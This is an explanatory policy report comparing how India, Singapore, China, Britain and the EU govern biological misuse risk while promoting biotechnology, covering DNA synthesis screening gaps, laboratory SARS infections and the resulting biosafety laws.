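The best-known target, a bioeconomy of $300 billion by 2030, comes from the department and BIRAC. NITI Aayog puts the 2025 figure at $195.3 billion, so reaching the target would take growth of about 9 per cent a year, half the recent rate. In its own roadmap, published in July 2026, NITI Aayog projects $392 billion by 2030 and $691 billion by 2035. Its proposals include six national "missions", a growth fund of 500 billion rupees ($5.8 billion) and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could test new products under modified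 approval rules.

Much of this growth would have little to do with dangerous biology. The largest segment includes biofuels, bioplastics and industrial enzymes. A mission called BioX Foundry is more relevant to dual-use risk. It is a network of automated laboratories for designing, building and testing engineered organisms. By 2035 it is supposed to produce at least 100 synthetic biology start-ups, the kind of companies that order synthetic DNA.

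In the roadmap, "biosecurity" mostly means spotting outbreaks. Another mission, the One Health Grid, would connect 23 high-containment laboratories with disease data from hospitals, farms and sewage. The network could detect an attack as well as a natural epidemic, but it would not stop someone from obtaining a pathogen. The roadmap mentions "dual-use" only in a list of threats to the industry, which also includes disputes over intellectual property and the loss of skilled workers. The threat is that other people's "apprehensions over dual-use technologies" will hold India back.

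In its survey of foreign strategies, NITI Aayog observes that China "explicitly integrates biosecurity governance" with its industrial aims, but the best practices it drew from the survey concern manufacturing, finance and measurement. Three of the roadmap's six lead contributors came from the drug company Biocon or from ABLE, the biotechnology trade association, which also supplied the growth projections. The glossary defines a proposed "BioRegulatory Authority", but no such body appears among the recommendations. The entry may be left over from an earlier draft.

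Indian politicians also use "biosecurity" in other senses. A second failed bill of 2013, on agricultural biosecurity, dealt with pests and animal diseases. In December 2024 a member of the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), asked whether India needed a "biosecurity law" to keep its citizens' genetic information from going abroad. Counting how often the word appears in Indian documents would therefore be misleading.

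### One document in four

In the National Academies workshop proceedings of 2026, Nidhi Adlakha of India's Regional Centre for Biotechnology reviewed four Indian government documents: BioE3, the Biotech-PRIDE guidelines on sharing biological data, guidelines for biobanks, and national guidelines for setting up and certifying biosafety level 3 laboratories, which handle pathogens that can cause serious disease when inhaled. Only the laboratory guidelines discussed dual-use research or risk assessment.

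Adlakha chose the documents because they bear on the security of "multi-omics" data (large datasets on people's genes, proteins and other molecules), so the one-in-four figure isn't an estimate of how much Indian policy ignores misuse. Officials who write about such data are likely to think first of privacy. Even so, Shambhavi Naik of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, told the workshop that "open access means open to misuse", and pointed to the layered access that India has put on its 10,000-genome database as a safeguard.

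The Department of Biotechnology issued the laboratory guidelines with the Indian Council of Medical Research in 2024, the same year as BioE3. The department discussed dual-use research in guidance for people who run laboratories, but gave it only a phrase when writing about growth. The workshop's organisers found a similar split abroad. None of seven international documents with "bioeconomy" in the title addressed dual-use research, and one speaker, Espona, remarked that biosecurity documents also leave out the bioeconomy.

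### Twenty-four DNA suppliers

The most concrete evidence on India concerns synthetic DNA. Suryesh Namdeo presented it to the workshop on behalf of IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation that develops free screening software. He identified 24 companies selling synthetic DNA or RNA in India, mostly in New Delhi, Bangalore and Hyderabad. Seven or eight make it themselves. The others are distributors or subsidiaries of multinational companies, most of them American.

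Namdeo found "no evidence of sequence screening" at any of the companies that make DNA in India. None belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry group whose members agree to screen, and only two use an order form that asks for enough information to check a customer. No Indian law requires them to do more. The national biosafety guidelines do not require screening of customers or sequences, and do not refer to a list of dangerous sequences.

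Namdeo said that companies were reluctant to give interviews or describe their practices, so the team may have missed one that screens. The team also didn't establish whether the multinationals screen their Indian orders, although most of the American ones belong to the consortium. But a company that screened would have good reason to tell a biosecurity researcher, and the inadequate order forms are direct evidence that most of the local manufacturers can't check their customers properly.

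The companies' likely reasons are mainly commercial. Screening costs money, and a firm that pays for it may lose business to competitors that don't. Companies also fear that talking about the problem will bring heavy regulation. Namdeo added that very few people in Indian industry, universities or government "know or seriously think about biosecurity". A law requiring every supplier to screen would deal with the competition problem. Namdeo also suggested tax credits and free software, which would reduce the cost but let each firm decide whether to screen.

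Distributors are a harder problem. Sarawagi and Namdeo's *Governing the code of life* reports on a February 2026 workshop in Bengaluru, where participants discussed DNA that arrives from the United States or China through local resellers. The foreign manufacturer may check the order, but nobody in India checks who uses the product. The participants couldn't agree on who should be responsible.

Much of this evidence comes from Namdeo, who presented the supplier findings and co-wrote both the account of the Bengaluru workshop and The Wire Science's *Why India Needs a National Biosecurity Policy*. There is some independent support from Sharma, who had already found in 2020 that Indian rules on importing and exporting pathogens didn't adequately cover DNA ordered online.

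### Could existing law do the job?

The best defence of India's position is that it already has most of the laws it needs. Namdeo told the National Academies workshop that existing rules on the environment, genetically modified organisms, laboratories and national security could govern DNA synthesis "with some regulatory and administrative tweaking".

India already has some of the rules needed to control dual-use risk. A 2005 statute on weapons of mass destruction forbids anyone to unlawfully make, acquire or possess a biological weapon, and controls exports of related equipment and technology. Prosecutors could use the anti-terrorism provisions of the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act against someone who tried to build a weapon from synthetic DNA. India also belongs to the Australia Group, which coordinates its members' export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.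 The 1989 rules already provide for approvals, committees and inspections at private companies, whereas American officials have less authority over laboratories that take no federal money.

The government made the 1989 rules under powers in the Environment (Protection) Act, so it might also be able to add a screening duty quickly, without waiting for parliament. It is uncertain whether an environmental statute can authorise such a duty, and participants in Bengaluru recommended amending existing laws or passing new ones to give screening a specific legal basis.

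At present, though, these laws place no duty on the supplier. The weapons statute allows the state to punish someone who builds a weapon, but doesn't oblige the company that sold the DNA to check the order. The 1989 rules mainly cover organisms and cells, and a short strand of DNA is arguably neither. Institutional biosafety committees would struggle to check buyers, as has been proposed, because they meet only once or twice a year and their members are trained in biosafety, not in spotting misuse. This is fixable, but it would take money and a government decision.

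Another defence is that the danger in India is small. Truthdig reported that Indian researchers mostly work with pathogens that already circulate widely, and tend not to do experiments meant to make them deadlier or more transmissible. That is a fair reason for India to worry less than the United States about research like that behind the H5N1 dispute. It is a weaker reason not to screen DNA orders, because the people screening is meant to catch may not be mainstream researchers.

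### What changed in 2026

Promotion moved faster than control in 2026. In February the science minister launched a BIRAC fund for biotechnology (News On AIR, *Union Minister Dr Jitendra Singh launches the BIRAC-Research, Development & Innovation Fund*, 2026). In July he described to parliament a significant expansion of research that combines biotechnology with AI (Indian Pharma Post, *Govt expands AI-driven biotech research*, 2026). The Observer Research Foundation (2025), a Delhi think tank, had already written that this combination was in a "policy vacuum" in India.

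Also in July, a distributor near Delhi agreed to sell DNA Script's benchtop synthesisers throughout the country, according to BioSpectrum India's *DNA Script expands access to on-demand DNA synthesis in India* (2026). These machines let users make DNA without going through suppliers' checks, and India has no rule requiring screening to be built in to them.

In 2026, the Bengaluru participants recommended a national biosecurity policy that would make screening a condition of selling DNA in India, an official list of dangerous sequences, and a single authority for biosafety, biosecurity and biodefence. They also suggested that funders and universities work with ABLE on voluntary standards until there was a law. Five months later, the roadmap that ABLE helped to write did not mention screening DNA orders.

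Critics of the roadmap didn't necessarily raise the risk of misuse. Naik had warned about it at the National Academies workshop, but responded to the roadmap in July by asking for cheaper raw materials, more private capital and a full bioeconomy ministry, without mentioning misuse. Even someone who knows the risk well may leave it out when discussing growth.

### The four checks and the dual mandate

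India does fairly well on the four checks for laboratory accidents and harmful releases. The 1989 rules identify the risk, assign it to particular committees and bind private companies. Funding is harder to judge, but some committees seldom meet and some states never set theirs up, which suggests too little money or interest.

India does much worse on misuse. The weapons statute and the 2024 laboratory guidelines name the threat, but the growth plans contain only a vague phrase. Under non-binding disaster guidelines from 2008, the home ministry handles bioterrorism and the defence ministry handles biological warfare, while The Wire Science describes biosecurity as divided among health, science and defence officials with no common policy. No agency is responsible for ensuring that suppliers check their orders, so there is no programme to fund. The binding rules would punish an attacker but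 require nothing of the companies that might unknowingly supply one. India therefore fails the overall test for synthetic DNA, and "neglect" is a fair word for this because Sharma described the gap publicly in 2020.

It is much less clear that the dual mandate is to blame. The Department of Biotechnology does have a conflict of interest, because it would be a natural choice to write a screening requirement that would impose costs on companies it is trying to help. But the same department covered dual-use research in its laboratory guidelines, and NITI Aayog, which doesn't regulate biotechnology, left misuse out of its roadmap too. Sharma and Namdeo mostly blame fragmentation, in which too many bodies share the work. That is nearly the opposite of one department having too much of it.

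The 2013 bill is the closest India came to testing an independent regulator, and it suggests that independence wouldn't have been enough. Had it passed, the bill would have created a biosafety authority with no promotional duties, but India's DNA suppliers could still have shipped orders without checking them. The authority's remit would also have had to cover misuse.

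## Singapore and China: biosafety laws that followed laboratory accidents

India's binding rules cover accidents but barely address misuse. Singapore and China also promoted biotechnology strongly, and both later passed broad laws on biological risk that bind public and private laboratories and include penalties for making weapons. These laws are the best evidence so far against the claim that governments neglect the dangers of a technology they promote. Within a year of the end of the 2003 SARS epidemic, researchers in both countries caught the virus from a laboratory. Those accidents hastened new safety rules, but the provisions against misuse mostly had other causes.

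### Singapore's biomedical drive and the infection of 2003

Singapore launched its biomedical sciences initiative in June 2000 to make the industry a pillar of the economy. *Singapore's Biomedical Sciences Strategy* (Beh, 2004) reports that a committee of ministers supervised the initiative and Philip Yeo led the committee that carried it out. Yeo also chaired A*STAR, the state research agency, and co-chaired the Economic Development Board, which attracts foreign companies. In another article that year, Beh listed the three main agencies involved, all of which funded research or brought in investment.

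In 2001, trade minister George Yeo broke ground on the Biopolis, a research campus for 2,000 scientists. He said public research would get more than S$1 billion over five years, companies another S$1 billion for research in Singapore, and students S$500 million in scholarships (*Speech by George Yeo, Minister for Trade & Industry*, 2001). He didn't mention biosafety or misuse, although the anthrax attacks in the United States had taken place that autumn. That omission is unsurprising in a groundbreaking speech, but Singapore also had no comprehensive law on laboratories that handled dangerous microbes.

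On 23 August 2003, a 27-year-old doctoral student studying West Nile virus worked at the Environmental Health Institute, a government laboratory. The institute specialised in diseases such as dengue, but during the SARS epidemic it had agreed to grow live SARS virus for researchers developing diagnostic kits, as Singapore's Ministry of the Environment and National Environment Agency explained in *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003). The student fell ill three and a half days after working there. WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003) describes this as the first confirmed SARS case anywhere since June.

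The student was the only person infected. An 11-member panel led by Antony Della-Porta, a WHO biosafety expert, investigated the case. The frozen sample the student had handled contained both West Nile and SARS virus, and the SARS virus from his body closely matched the laboratory's strain. The panel concluded that poor procedures had let one virus contaminate the other. According to CIDRAP's *Singapore man acquired SARS in government lab, panel says* (2003), the panel also found structural faults, inadequate training and bad record-keeping at the institute, and advised keeping the laboratory shut until the institute had corrected them.

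The panel's main recommendation was a national legal framework to bring laboratories up to international standards. *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (Singapore Ministry of Health, 2003) reported that the panel also wanted certification of buildings and procedures, regular audits, and training for everyone in high-containment laboratories. The ministry had asked only about the infection and biosafety, so the panel had no particular reason to consider whether someone might steal the virus.

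### What Singapore's Act requires

Singapore's Biological Agents and Toxins Act came into force on 3 January 2006. It sorts microbes and toxins into five schedules, with stricter controls on the more dangerous ones. Balaji Sadasivan, the minister who took the bill through parliament, said that 93 microbes and five toxins fell under the stricter schedules, and that 37 of those microbes and all the toxins carried a specific bioterrorism risk (*The Biological Agents And Toxins Act Second Reading Speech*, 2005).

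A laboratory needs official approval to hold one of these agents. It must normally pass an annual inspection by an outside certifier. Its operator must appoint a biosafety committee, assess risks, train staff and keep an inventory. If terrorists could use the agent, the site must also become a "protected place" under security law. Nobody may send any biological agent by post or carry it on public transport.

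The penalties are heavier for malice than for carelessness. Under Singapore's *Biological Agents and Toxins Act 2005* (Law Revision Commission, 2005), possessing a First Schedule agent without approval can bring up to 12 months in prison, or up to 10 years for agents in the schedule's more tightly controlled second part. Anyone who develops, acquires or uses any biological agent for a "non-peaceful purpose" faces up to life imprisonment and a fine of S$1 million. These rules apply regardless of who funds the work, so a privately funded start-up can't avoid them as it could avoid the American funding conditions.

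The Act does much less about dangerous knowledge and synthetic DNA. None of its 63 sections sets up a review of research whose results could help an attacker, or requires DNA suppliers to check their customers. Its definition of a biological agent includes any component of a microbe that can cause disease. That might cover a complete viral genome, but probably not the short fragments someone could assemble into one. Officials could require a review of a risky experiment as a condition of approval, but the Act leaves this to their judgement.

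### How far the accident explains the Singapore law

Singapore was probably already moving towards legislation before the SARS infection. In April 2005, the director of medical services said in *Redi Regional Meeting On International Laboratory Biosafety & Biosecurity* (Satku, 2005) that a National Biosafety Committee had been appointed to study gaps in biosafety. After the infection, he said, "no efforts were spared to hasten" a law based on the committee's proposals. He didn't say when the committee started, but "hasten" suggests that the accident sped up existing work.

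In *Public Consultation On The Proposed Biological Agents And Toxins Act* (2005), the health ministry justified the bill by citing the growing number of laboratories as Singapore tried to become a biomedical hub, the SARS infections in Singapore, Taiwan and China, and the threat of terrorism. It also described the American select agent rules and Britain's 2001 anti-terrorism act. Sadasivan began his speech to parliament with the anthrax letters before turning to SARS.

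The accident explains some parts of the Act better than others. Certification and training closely match the panel's recommendations, and the ministry would probably have taken longer to require them without an infection at a government laboratory. Life sentences and protected places weren't in the panel's published recommendations. They fit better with the anthrax attack, the foreign laws and the membership of the ministry's advisory committees, which included the home affairs ministry and two defence research bodies, according to the Ministry of Health's *About BATA*.

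A*STAR and JTC, the state developer that built the Biopolis, had seats too. So agencies that promoted the industry helped shape its safety law, and ministers presented the law as good for business. Sadasivan said it would improve Singapore's international standing and that the hub needed high-containment laboratories. The law doesn't seem to have harmed the industry much. BioSpectrum (2013) reported that biomedical manufacturing output rose nearly fivefold between 2000 and 2012.

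In September 2026, the government proposed moving responsibility for the Act from the health ministry to the Health Sciences Authority, which regulates medicines and medical devices. Rahayu Mahzam (2026) said in *Health Sciences Authority (Amendment) and Other Matters Bill 2nd Reading* that the transfer was planned for November, and promised companies clearer and more predictable regulation. The authority's chief executive would have to consult the Director-General of Health before approving certain high-risk agents, but would make the final decision.

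The opposition politician Dennis Tan supported the bill but asked for annual figures on inspections, serious incidents and penalties (Tan's *Speech by Dennis Tan Lip Fong On Health Sciences Authority (Amendment)*, 2026). Rahayu Mahzam replied that it was "premature to prescribe specific performance indicators". Twenty years after the Act came into force, a member of parliament was still asking for basic information about how well regulators enforce it and the other health laws.

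### China's growth plans and the Beijing outbreak

China has promoted biotechnology for longer than Singapore and on a far larger scale. In its 2012 plan for the biological industry, the State Council, China's cabinet, said the effort had begun more than 30 years earlier. It had approved a dedicated plan for 2006–10, and it reported that the industry's output had since grown by an average of 22.9 per cent a year, to about 2 trillion yuan in 2011. Provinces followed with their own strategies and built parks to attract biotechnology companies, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *A Biotech Blind Spot*. The national plan for 2021–25 gave biotechnology a priority similar to AI's.

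The laboratory outbreak came early in this expansion. Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing developed SARS in late March and mid-April 2004. According to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004), the institute had experimented with live virus that winter, but neither researcher was known to have worked with it. Unlike the Singapore infection, this outbreak spread to other people. Fleck, in *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain*, counted nine infections and one death, and called it the third of four laboratory-linked SARS outbreaks since July 2003.

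The health ministry's investigation pointed to virus that staff had treated to kill it, then used in an ordinary laboratory without properly checking that the treatment had worked. The head of the Chinese disease control centre, which ran the institute, resigned.

In November 2004 the State Council issued regulations on pathogen laboratories. They divided microbes into four classes and laboratories into four safety levels, and made official approval mandatory for work with the most dangerous microbes. They dealt mainly with accidents but also required laboratories to prevent theft. The regulations came seven months after the outbreak, so the accident probably sped them up. But the far worse SARS epidemic of 2003 had already given officials strong reasons to regulate laboratories that kept the virus.

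### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had knowingly broken Chinese ethical guidelines and exposed the girls to unknown risks that they could pass on to their children. His experiment was neither a laboratory accident nor an attempt to hurt anyone. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

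The scandal led China to make implanting gene-edited embryos a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. South China Morning Post's *Legal experts urge people to take new Chinese biosecurity law seriously* mentions the new offence alongside the penalties for smuggling human genetic material. Health officials also drafted rules on new biomedical techniques in February 2019, but the State Council didn't adopt regulations on these techniques until September 2025, and the regulations took effect on 1 May 2026. These measures protect patients and future children but would do little to stop someone from engineering a pathogen.

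### The Biosecurity Law

China's Biosecurity Law took effect on 15 April 2021. *Significance of and outlook for the Biosecurity Law* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the country's first comprehensive law on the subject. The legislative record in NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) suggests that the law was not a reaction to the gene-edited babies scandal or the COVID-19 pandemic, although it came after the first and during the second. It was already in the legislature's five-year programme, published in September 2018, two months before He Jiankui's announcement. The programme placed it in the third category, for subjects that needed more study.

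Legislators received a first draft of China's biosecurity law in October 2019, before anyone had identified COVID-19. In response to the pandemic, the legislature put the bill in the top category of a special public health programme and passed it within months. COVID-19 therefore explains the law's quick passage better than its origin. He Jiankui's experiment may have influenced the article that restricts clinical research on new techniques to qualified institutions and staff, but it can't explain why a biosecurity law was on the agenda.

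Besides laboratories, the law's eight subjects include epidemics, invasive species, antibiotic resistance, and bioterrorism. Article 2 includes the stable development of biotechnology in its definition of biosecurity, and LexisNexis' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) has an article committing the state to support the biotechnology industry. The Chinese term, *shengwu anquan*, means both biosafety and biosecurity.

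The *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (official translation, China Daily, 2020) has detailed rules on accidents. Officials sort biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk research, and they must get approval or register the work and assess its risks. Companies whose plants handle pathogens must follow the laboratory rules. Individuals may not set up pathogen laboratories.

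China's provisions on misuse are also broader than Singapore's in some respects. The law bans biological weapons and any help in acquiring them. Government departments must list organisms, equipment and technology that terrorists could use, and monitor trade in them. The police supervise security at high-level laboratories. Buyers must register listed equipment and "special biological factors" so that officials can trace them. This system could cover benchtop DNA synthesisers or synthetic DNA, but only if officials list them. The law itself doesn't require suppliers to screen orders.

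China's law also doesn't single out research that produces dangerous knowledge. Officials classify projects by their potential harm to health, farming, industry and the environment. This might cover an experiment like those in the H5N1 dispute, but it doesn't require anyone to consider how an attacker could use the results. The fines suggest that lawmakers were more concerned about foreign organisations taking Chinese genetic material than about unsafe research. According to China Daily's text of the law, an organisation that ignores research safety norms pays at most 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), although it may face criminal charges if the breach is a crime. A foreign organisation that illegally collects Chinese genetic material pays at least 1 million yuan.

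### Biosecurity in the 2022 bioeconomy plan

In May 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, published the country's first five-year plan for the bioeconomy. The plan calls for the bioeconomy to make up a rising share of national output and for more companies to have yearly revenue above 10 billion yuan. It does not set the target of 22 trillion yuan ($3.3 trillion) that Caixin's *China Launches First 'Bioeconomy' Five-Year Plan* (2022) reported.

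Biosecurity is one of the plan's four priority fields, alongside medicine, agriculture and products made from biomass, and one of the plan's eight chapters is devoted to it. That is far more space than the single phrase in India's BioE3 policy or the sentence in the American Blueprint of 2012. The commission also tied the plan to the Biosecurity Law by repeating the law's requirements to trace important equipment and to assess the risks of experiments with highly pathogenic microbes.

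Most of the chapter, however, concerns epidemics. The commission called for disease surveillance, vaccines, emergency stockpiles and stricter border checks. It didn't mention bioterrorism, biological weapons or deliberate misuse, and its list of ministries coordinating the plan includes neither the police nor the defence ministry. Elsewhere in the plan, it proposed workstations that would design biological parts with machine learning and assemble them with robots, but it didn't say who should check what people make with the workstations. NITI Aayog was right that China integrates biosecurity with its industrial aims, but the biosecurity in the plan is mainly disease control.

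The planners could reasonably leave weapons to the security agencies and the Biosecurity Law's chapter on them. The weakness is in the area between epidemics and weapons, where a legitimate company or laboratory might unknowingly help someone who intends harm.

The 2022 plan ran until 2025. In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee named biomanufacturing as one of the new growth industries for 2026–30 and, in the same document, listed biology among the fields in which the state should strengthen national security. China's highest-level plans therefore still include both growth and security, but the wording is too general to show whether attention to misuse has increased.

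### What outsiders can check about enforcement

Outsiders can read China's laws and see the results of a few famous cases, such as He's conviction, but they can't easily find out how often inspectors visit laboratories, what inspectors find, or how many projects they refuse. The Biosecurity Law lets inspectors enter sites, copy records and seize equipment, but the articles on inspections in China Daily's text don't require them to publish their findings. Government bodies decide what to release about major incidents. The law also forbids spreading "false biosecurity information", which might discourage a laboratory worker from reporting an accident that officials haven't acknowledged.

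Foreign access to China's laboratories has depended on the government's consent. In 2004 a joint team from the WHO and China entered the Beijing institute eight days after the first report of the outbreak. China was less forthcoming after COVID-19. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group on the origins of new pathogens said that China still hadn't provided information the group had requested about the work and safety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan. Because of this refusal, outsiders can't confirm that those laboratories followed the rules, though it doesn't prove that they were unsafe or that the pandemic began in one.

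Singapore publishes less than some of its legislators want, but still much more than China. Singapore's ministry published the panel's full report on the 2003 infection within weeks, including its criticism of a government laboratory. Opposition politicians can also question ministers in public about enforcement.

### The four checks

| Check | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk named? | Accidents, theft and terrorism, in the Act | Accidents, theft and terrorism in the law; mainly epidemics in the 2022 plan |
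| Is it assigned? | Health ministry, with a transfer to the Health Sciences Authority planned for November 2026 | Several departments and the military, under a national coordination body |
| Is it funded? | Regulators have staff and a budget; ministers promised more if needed | Local governments must budget for monitoring, stockpiles and research |
| Are the rules binding? | Yes, for public and private laboratories | Yes, for public and private laboratories, but outsiders can't verify enforcement |

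Singapore passes all four checks for laboratory accidents and the theft of known pathogens, although it is hard to judge whether its funding is adequate without published figures. China also passes if judged by its written rules. Neither country neglected these risks, and both governments kept promoting the industry while they regulated it.

Neither country's law clearly guards against the misuse of synthetic DNA or research results. Singapore's Act mainly regulates possession of listed agents, so it does little about a customer who orders DNA fragments that look harmless. China's law lets officials control such orders but doesn't require them to. Both governments accepted that their growing industries needed binding rules, but their most detailed rules cover the kind of accident that had already happened in their laboratories.

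## Britain and the European Union: adding misuse controls to biotechnology growth policy

Singapore and China regulate laboratories closely, but neither clearly requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. Britain has asked companies to do so since 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making checks compulsory in the European Biotech Act, a bill intended mainly to help the biotechnology industry grow. Both measures are evidence against the claim that growth policy always ignores misuse. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the controls take effect, and so far Britain's are voluntary and the EU's are only proposed.

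### What "responsible innovation" meant in Britain

In 2012, at the government's request, a group of scientists and business people chaired by Lionel Clarke of Shell wrote a national roadmap for synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and systems. They made responsible research and innovation one of its five themes. British consumers had turned against genetically modified food in the late 1990s, and in a public dialogue run by the research councils in 2010, participants had asked scientists what synthetic biology was for and who would benefit. This theme was mainly a response to such worries. It meant listening to the public, making useful products and obeying the existing rules on genetically modified organisms, which protect workers and the environment. The group paid much less attention to deliberate misuse.

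DSIT, the science ministry, kept responsible innovation as a priority in its 2023 vision for engineering biology, which promised £2 billion over ten years. The ministry still wanted public trust, but it now treated security as part of responsible innovation. It left most of the detail to the government's Biological Security Strategy, published six months earlier.

The newer meaning is clearest in the UK government's progress report of 14 July 2026, *UK Biological Security Strategy*. It lists responsible innovation among its measures to prevent biological threats, and the work under that heading includes DNA screening and the protection of genomic data. The older meaning also appears in the report. Officials plan research projects for secondary-school pupils to build "early public awareness and trust in engineering biology". They also count a £45 million fund for British engineering biology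 among the year's preventive achievements, though it is unclear how the fund would prevent an attack.

### A security plan that also promotes growth

Britain's first Biological Security Strategy, published in 2018, covered attacks by terrorists and states as well as natural disease, according to HSToday's *UK to Launch ‘Biothreats Radar’ While Addressing the Risks of Biotechnology*. The 2023 version, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy*, aims to make the country resilient to biological threats by 2030 and also calls for "stimulating innovation and growth" in the health and life sciences. Britain's growth plan for biotechnology, however, includes only limited security measures.

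The strategy divides the work among many departments. The Cabinet Office coordinates it, the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre leads on biological weapons, and DSIT leads on responsible innovation, which includes screening. DSIT therefore has to promote engineering biology and also persuade the field's suppliers to accept checks. This dual mandate is mild, since DSIT has only issued guidance and doesn't enforce it.

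The October 2024 guidance also asks laboratories to buy from suppliers that screen. The government announced a Biosecurity Leadership Council that month in a statement to parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 24th October 2024* (2024). In the council, officials would work with business and academic leaders to develop policies on responsible innovation.

By July 2026 the government had surveyed users and suppliers about the guidance, but its progress report doesn't say how many follow it. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, had also updated its statement on research that people might misuse. The statement sets out what the funder expects of those it supports. Like American grant conditions, it doesn't cover a laboratory that relies on investors.

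Most of the money went to other parts of the strategy. The government announced £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, including £1 billion for its animal health laboratories at Weybridge and £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down. These centres would help to identify an outbreak, whether natural or deliberate, but would do little to stop someone from ordering the DNA for a pathogen.

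The UK government said it aimed to decide within 12 months whether to give the screening guidance a statutory footing. It also planned to "scope options" for a law on biological security, including the dual-use risks of AI-enabled biology, "as soon as parliamentary time allows". Several more steps would be needed before screening became a legal duty, and Keir Starmer's government, which made these commitments, has since left office.

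### From sustainability to security in EU policy

The EU's bioeconomy strategies of 2012 and 2018 promoted the use of crops, forests, seas and waste to replace fossil resources. Their aims were food security, sustainable use of natural resources, less dependence on non-renewable resources, a stable climate, and jobs. The Commission was mainly concerned about ecological harms, such as exhausted soils and overfished seas. The strategies omitted misuse partly because other EU laws dealt with laboratory accidents and exports of dual-use equipment. But no EU law required suppliers to check orders for synthetic DNA from customers in Europe.

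The European Commission's case for the Biotech Act, set out in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), is mostly about lost business. American biopharmaceutical start-ups received about nine times as much late-stage funding as European ones. Over six years, 66 of the 67 EU biotechnology companies that went public did so on foreign stock exchanges. Multinational clinical trials took 113 days on average to approve, compared with 60 or fewer in most competing regions. The Commission therefore proposed quicker approvals, support for "strategic" projects, an investment scheme and wider use of AI.

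One of the proposal's seven pillars is preventing misuse and strengthening biodefence. The Commission also included biosecurity in the law's general objective, and argued that the potential for misuse increases as biotechnology becomes more accessible.

### What the Biotech Act would require

An annex to the proposal lists "biotechnology products of concern". Companies dealing in them would have to screen, keep records and make reports, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a guide by the law firm White & Case. The Commission gives the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens as an example of a product with significant potential for misuse. Suppliers would therefore do most of the checking, whether the customer was funded by a government grant or an investor. American screening rules still depend on the source of funding, because the bills to change that haven't passed.

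The Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, because it judged that separate national laws would differ too much. With 27 sets of rules, a supplier that didn't want to screen could move to the most lenient country and sell from there to the rest of the single market.

Penalties under the Biotech Act may still vary between EU countries. The nearest precedent is the EU's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can turn into bombs. Sellers must check certain buyers and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, but each national government sets its own penalties. If the final Act follows this model, a supplier that ignored its duties might pay a heavy fine in one country and a small one in another.

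The screening duties attach to products, so they would do little about a legitimate experiment whose published results could help an attacker.

### Where the proposal stands

The Commission published the regulation on 16 December 2025, together with a shorter directive on genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of human organs. The directive would make it easier to release engineered microbes into the environment, and it has moved much faster than the regulation.

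Health ministers agreed their position on the directive on 16 June 2026, but held only a first debate on the regulation that day (Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*). A July agenda from the Council of the EU (2026) shows national officials discussing the regulation's articles on clinical trials one by one. The European Parliament's *Amendments 603*, one batch of changes proposed by its members, runs to number 857. The full Parliament voted on the directive in late November, but European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists no vote on the regulation at that session. Negotiations on the directive's final text are due to begin on 7 December.

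The EU is therefore closer to loosening its rules on released microbes than to introducing controls on misuse, probably because the directive makes a few targeted changes, while the regulation amends six laws and creates new schemes. The misuse chapter doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. When Parliament's environment committee gave its opinion, EU Reporter expected the political fight to be over longer intellectual property protection for a small number of health products.

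The industry's importance gives politicians a strong reason to pass a growth bill, but any misuse controls in the bill have to wait while politicians argue about patents and clinical trials. If an EU regulation does pass, it would be much harder to revoke than Biden's bioeconomy order was.

### Why misuse entered

The COVID-19 pandemic probably made misuse controls easier to argue for rather than prompting the idea. It came too late to explain British policy, which had covered deliberate biological attacks since 2018. The pandemic raised the political priority of biological threats, and ministers still cite it when they ask for money. In the EU, it also led to a 2022 regulation on cross-border health threats, which the Commission says the Biotech Act would complement.

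Security officials had a clear role in Britain. The security strategy put DSIT in charge of responsible innovation and gave it public commitments to report on. DSIT might have written the screening guidance anyway, but its commitments under a wider security programme make the subject hard for a growth ministry to drop.

Security officials are much less visible in the European case. Health ministers debated the regulation, and EU Reporter names Parliament's health and industry committees as responsible for it. The Commission already had security concerns, having named biotechnology in 2023 as one of four technologies critical to economic security. But the Biotech Act is legally based on the treaty articles on the single market, public health and industry, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

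Another possible explanation is that industry wanted equal rules. The European Commission says the safeguards would prevent misuse and "set a level playing field". It argues in the proposal that different or missing national rules on screening raise costs and put some competitors at a disadvantage. This may reflect lobbying by suppliers that already screen, but the Commission legally needed a single-market argument to propose the rules at all, so its wording doesn't show who wanted them.

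Companies and business associations sent 113 of the 222 responses to the European Commission's 2025 call for evidence. Businesses mostly wanted faster approvals and more capital, though small companies also raised dual-use risks. In the Commission's summary, the complaints about inconsistent compliance under voluntary screening came from academic institutions and non-governmental organisations. American DNA manufacturers have openly asked for compulsory screening, but in Europe the pressure for controls appears to have come more from outside experts than from industry.

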